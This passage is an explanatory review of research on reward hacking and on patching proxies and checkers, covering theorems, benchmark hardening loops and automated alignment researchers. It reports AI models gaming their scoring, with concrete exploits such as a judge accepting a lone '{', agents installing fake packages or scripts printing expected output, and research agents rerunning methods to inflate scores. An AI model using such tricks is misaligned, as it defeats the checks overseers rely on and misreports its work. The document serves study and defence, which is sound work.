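The second theorem is more encouraging. As first stated, it guaranteed that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this condition was too weak. With exactly two policies, for example, any two non-constant rewards either rank the policies the same way, which makes them equivalent, or are hackable. The corrected theorem also requires that the policies'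 visit frequencies, plotted as points, do not all lie on one line.

A third theorem covers simplifications in a strict sense, which may treat unequal policies as equal but must keep every existing tie and never reverse a ranking. For a finite set of policies, the test is to group the policies by true value and find the differences in visit frequencies within each group. A non-constant simplification exists if and only if these differences, taken together, span at least two fewer independent directions than the differences among all the policies. If the true reward already contains many varied ties, such a simplification may not exist.

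A designer who adds a penalty creates a new proxy. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, the first theorem implies that every patched proxy will rank some pair of policies wrongly unless it ranks them all correctly or is constant. Like Zagzebski's recipe, this rules out complete success for a class of repairs but not convergence. The theorem doesn't distinguish one trivial misranking from a million disastrous ones, or establish whether training will find them.

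Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts even excellent policies that the proxy undervalues and that an agent is unlikely to find. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. Experiments are therefore needed to show how often agents exploit a patched reward in practice.

### Blocking one exploit

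Language models often exploit the way their work is scored. A 2025 report by the evaluator METR, cited in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes the same problem in an early training run, where 12 per cent of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, and 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward, exploited leaked reference solutions. The developers then removed the leaks they had identified.

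In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested what happens after a single patch. They trained a small language model on maths problems, and its only reward came from a second language model that judged its answers. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each exploit, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. For example, if 2.13 per cent of the 256 responses in a training step contain an exploit and the judge accepts it 61 per cent of the time, the model receives about 3.3 rewards per step from that exploit. In all 12 main runs in which the model came to rely on an exploit, it first adopted the one with the highest figure.

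They then repeated four of these runs with a rule blocking one exploit, and the model still learned to exploit the judge in all four. In two of them, they blocked the exploit that the model had adopted first in the original run. The model switched to another, and the patch delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. In the other two runs, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which exploit came first, because the model had been using a different one.

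When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit, the exploit with the next-highest expected number of rewards replaced it in one run, and the one with the third-highest replaced it in the other. In these runs, the expected number of rewards predicted the replacement imperfectly, but better than similarity to the blocked exploit, which Yudkowsky's argument would lead one to expect to determine the switch.

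The judge had accepted the other exploits all along. The researchers had also planted the exploits in the model's earlier training, because such a small model hardly ever produces them by itself. There was no exploitation in three control runs without planted exploits, or in any run with the judge xVerify, which accepted each exploit on at most 0.4 per cent of problems. Using a better judge therefore prevented exploitation, which blocking one exploit had not done.

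### Patching again and again

Zhong and colleagues tested 1,968 computer tasks and found that leading models could pass 323 of them, or 16 per cent, without doing the work. In one task, an agent has to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Models cheated on this task in three ways, and blocking any one of them leaves the other two available. They installed fake packages, started a dummy process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected text.

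The team therefore automated the cycle. One language model looks for an exploit, a second patches the program that checks the work, and a test confirms that the new checker still accepts an honest solution. They ran this on KernelBench, a set of tasks for writing fast code for graphics chips. To measure progress, they had a stronger model write attacks based on publicly reported exploits. The patches often made parts of the checker too strict, so the team also measured versions in which a model had relaxed those parts.

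| Round | Attacks that work, as patched | Honest solutions accepted, as patched | Attacks that work, after relaxing | Honest solutions accepted, after relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 62% | 98% | | |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

By round 5, the patches had stopped most attacks, but they had also blocked the standard way of submitting code. The test of honest solutions didn't detect this because its only reference solution submitted code differently. In round 11, the patching model identified the problem and narrowed the clause responsible, but then copied the broad clause back from other tasks. Relaxing the checker let many attacks succeed again at round 5 but none from round 8 onwards, so the later patches distinguished exploits from honest work.

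The zeros call for some caution because the researchers generated their test attacks once and ran the same ones against every version of the checker. The attacking model inside the loop could read each new version, and it was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds. The successive versions may have been converging on safety against known attacks only.

On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks, patching reduced the success rate of known attacks only from 50 to 39 per cent. For attacks that a stronger model devised without hints, the rate fell from 39 to 17 per cent. The share of honest solutions that the checkers accepted also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent. For example, a new check on a statistics task caught programs that faked their results but rejected a legitimate change to the method. In another task, the agent had to erase a file by overwriting it several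 times. The checker could not distinguish this from ordinary deletion, so no patch to the checker could solve the problem.

Other researchers report a larger gain with fewer drawbacks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use tools over several steps, hardening the environment cut exploitation from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing success on the tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also has a model attack the checker again after each accepted repair. That process can end because the budget for further rounds has run out, so exploits may remain.

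The cycle of loopholes and patches did not stabilise in the study by Liu and colleagues, which used 72 simulated sets of social rules. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model trained only to score well rediscovered 61 per cent of those loopholes, all of them faults in the original rules. New patches often blocked one version of a trick but left the mechanism behind it intact. The cycle may have continued partly because the training gave extra reward to any permitted plan that beat the best score so far, which kept pushing the model to find better ones.

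### Ten failures in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported better results from changing a model's behaviour through further training. The researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

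For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five development tests. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on each test, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods achieved between 26 per cent (for giving in to users) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement.

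The gains carried over to tests that the agents had not used. Chen and colleagues kept one test per failure hidden, and for all ten failures the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Some hidden tests were quite different from the development tests, such as the one for reward hacking, a set of text adventures in which a player can gain points by acting unethically. The selected methods also did better than the untrained model in almost all of a series of improvised conversations designed to provoke the failure, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents developed a method on only one test, the improvement did not generalise, as one would expect from overfitting.

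The agents' methods became more complicated during each run, much as definitions of knowledge did. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones scored little or no better.

Alongside these improvements, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4 per cent of their attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts to cheat.

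Reducing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that significantly worsened any of them. The best solution scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agents had developed it using the same kind of simulated conversation used for scoring, so this was not a test on unseen material.

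In the patching experiments, Lyu and colleagues kept rewarding the model after they blocked an exploit, so it could still find another and be rewarded for it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tested their model after training had stopped, and they did not examine whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
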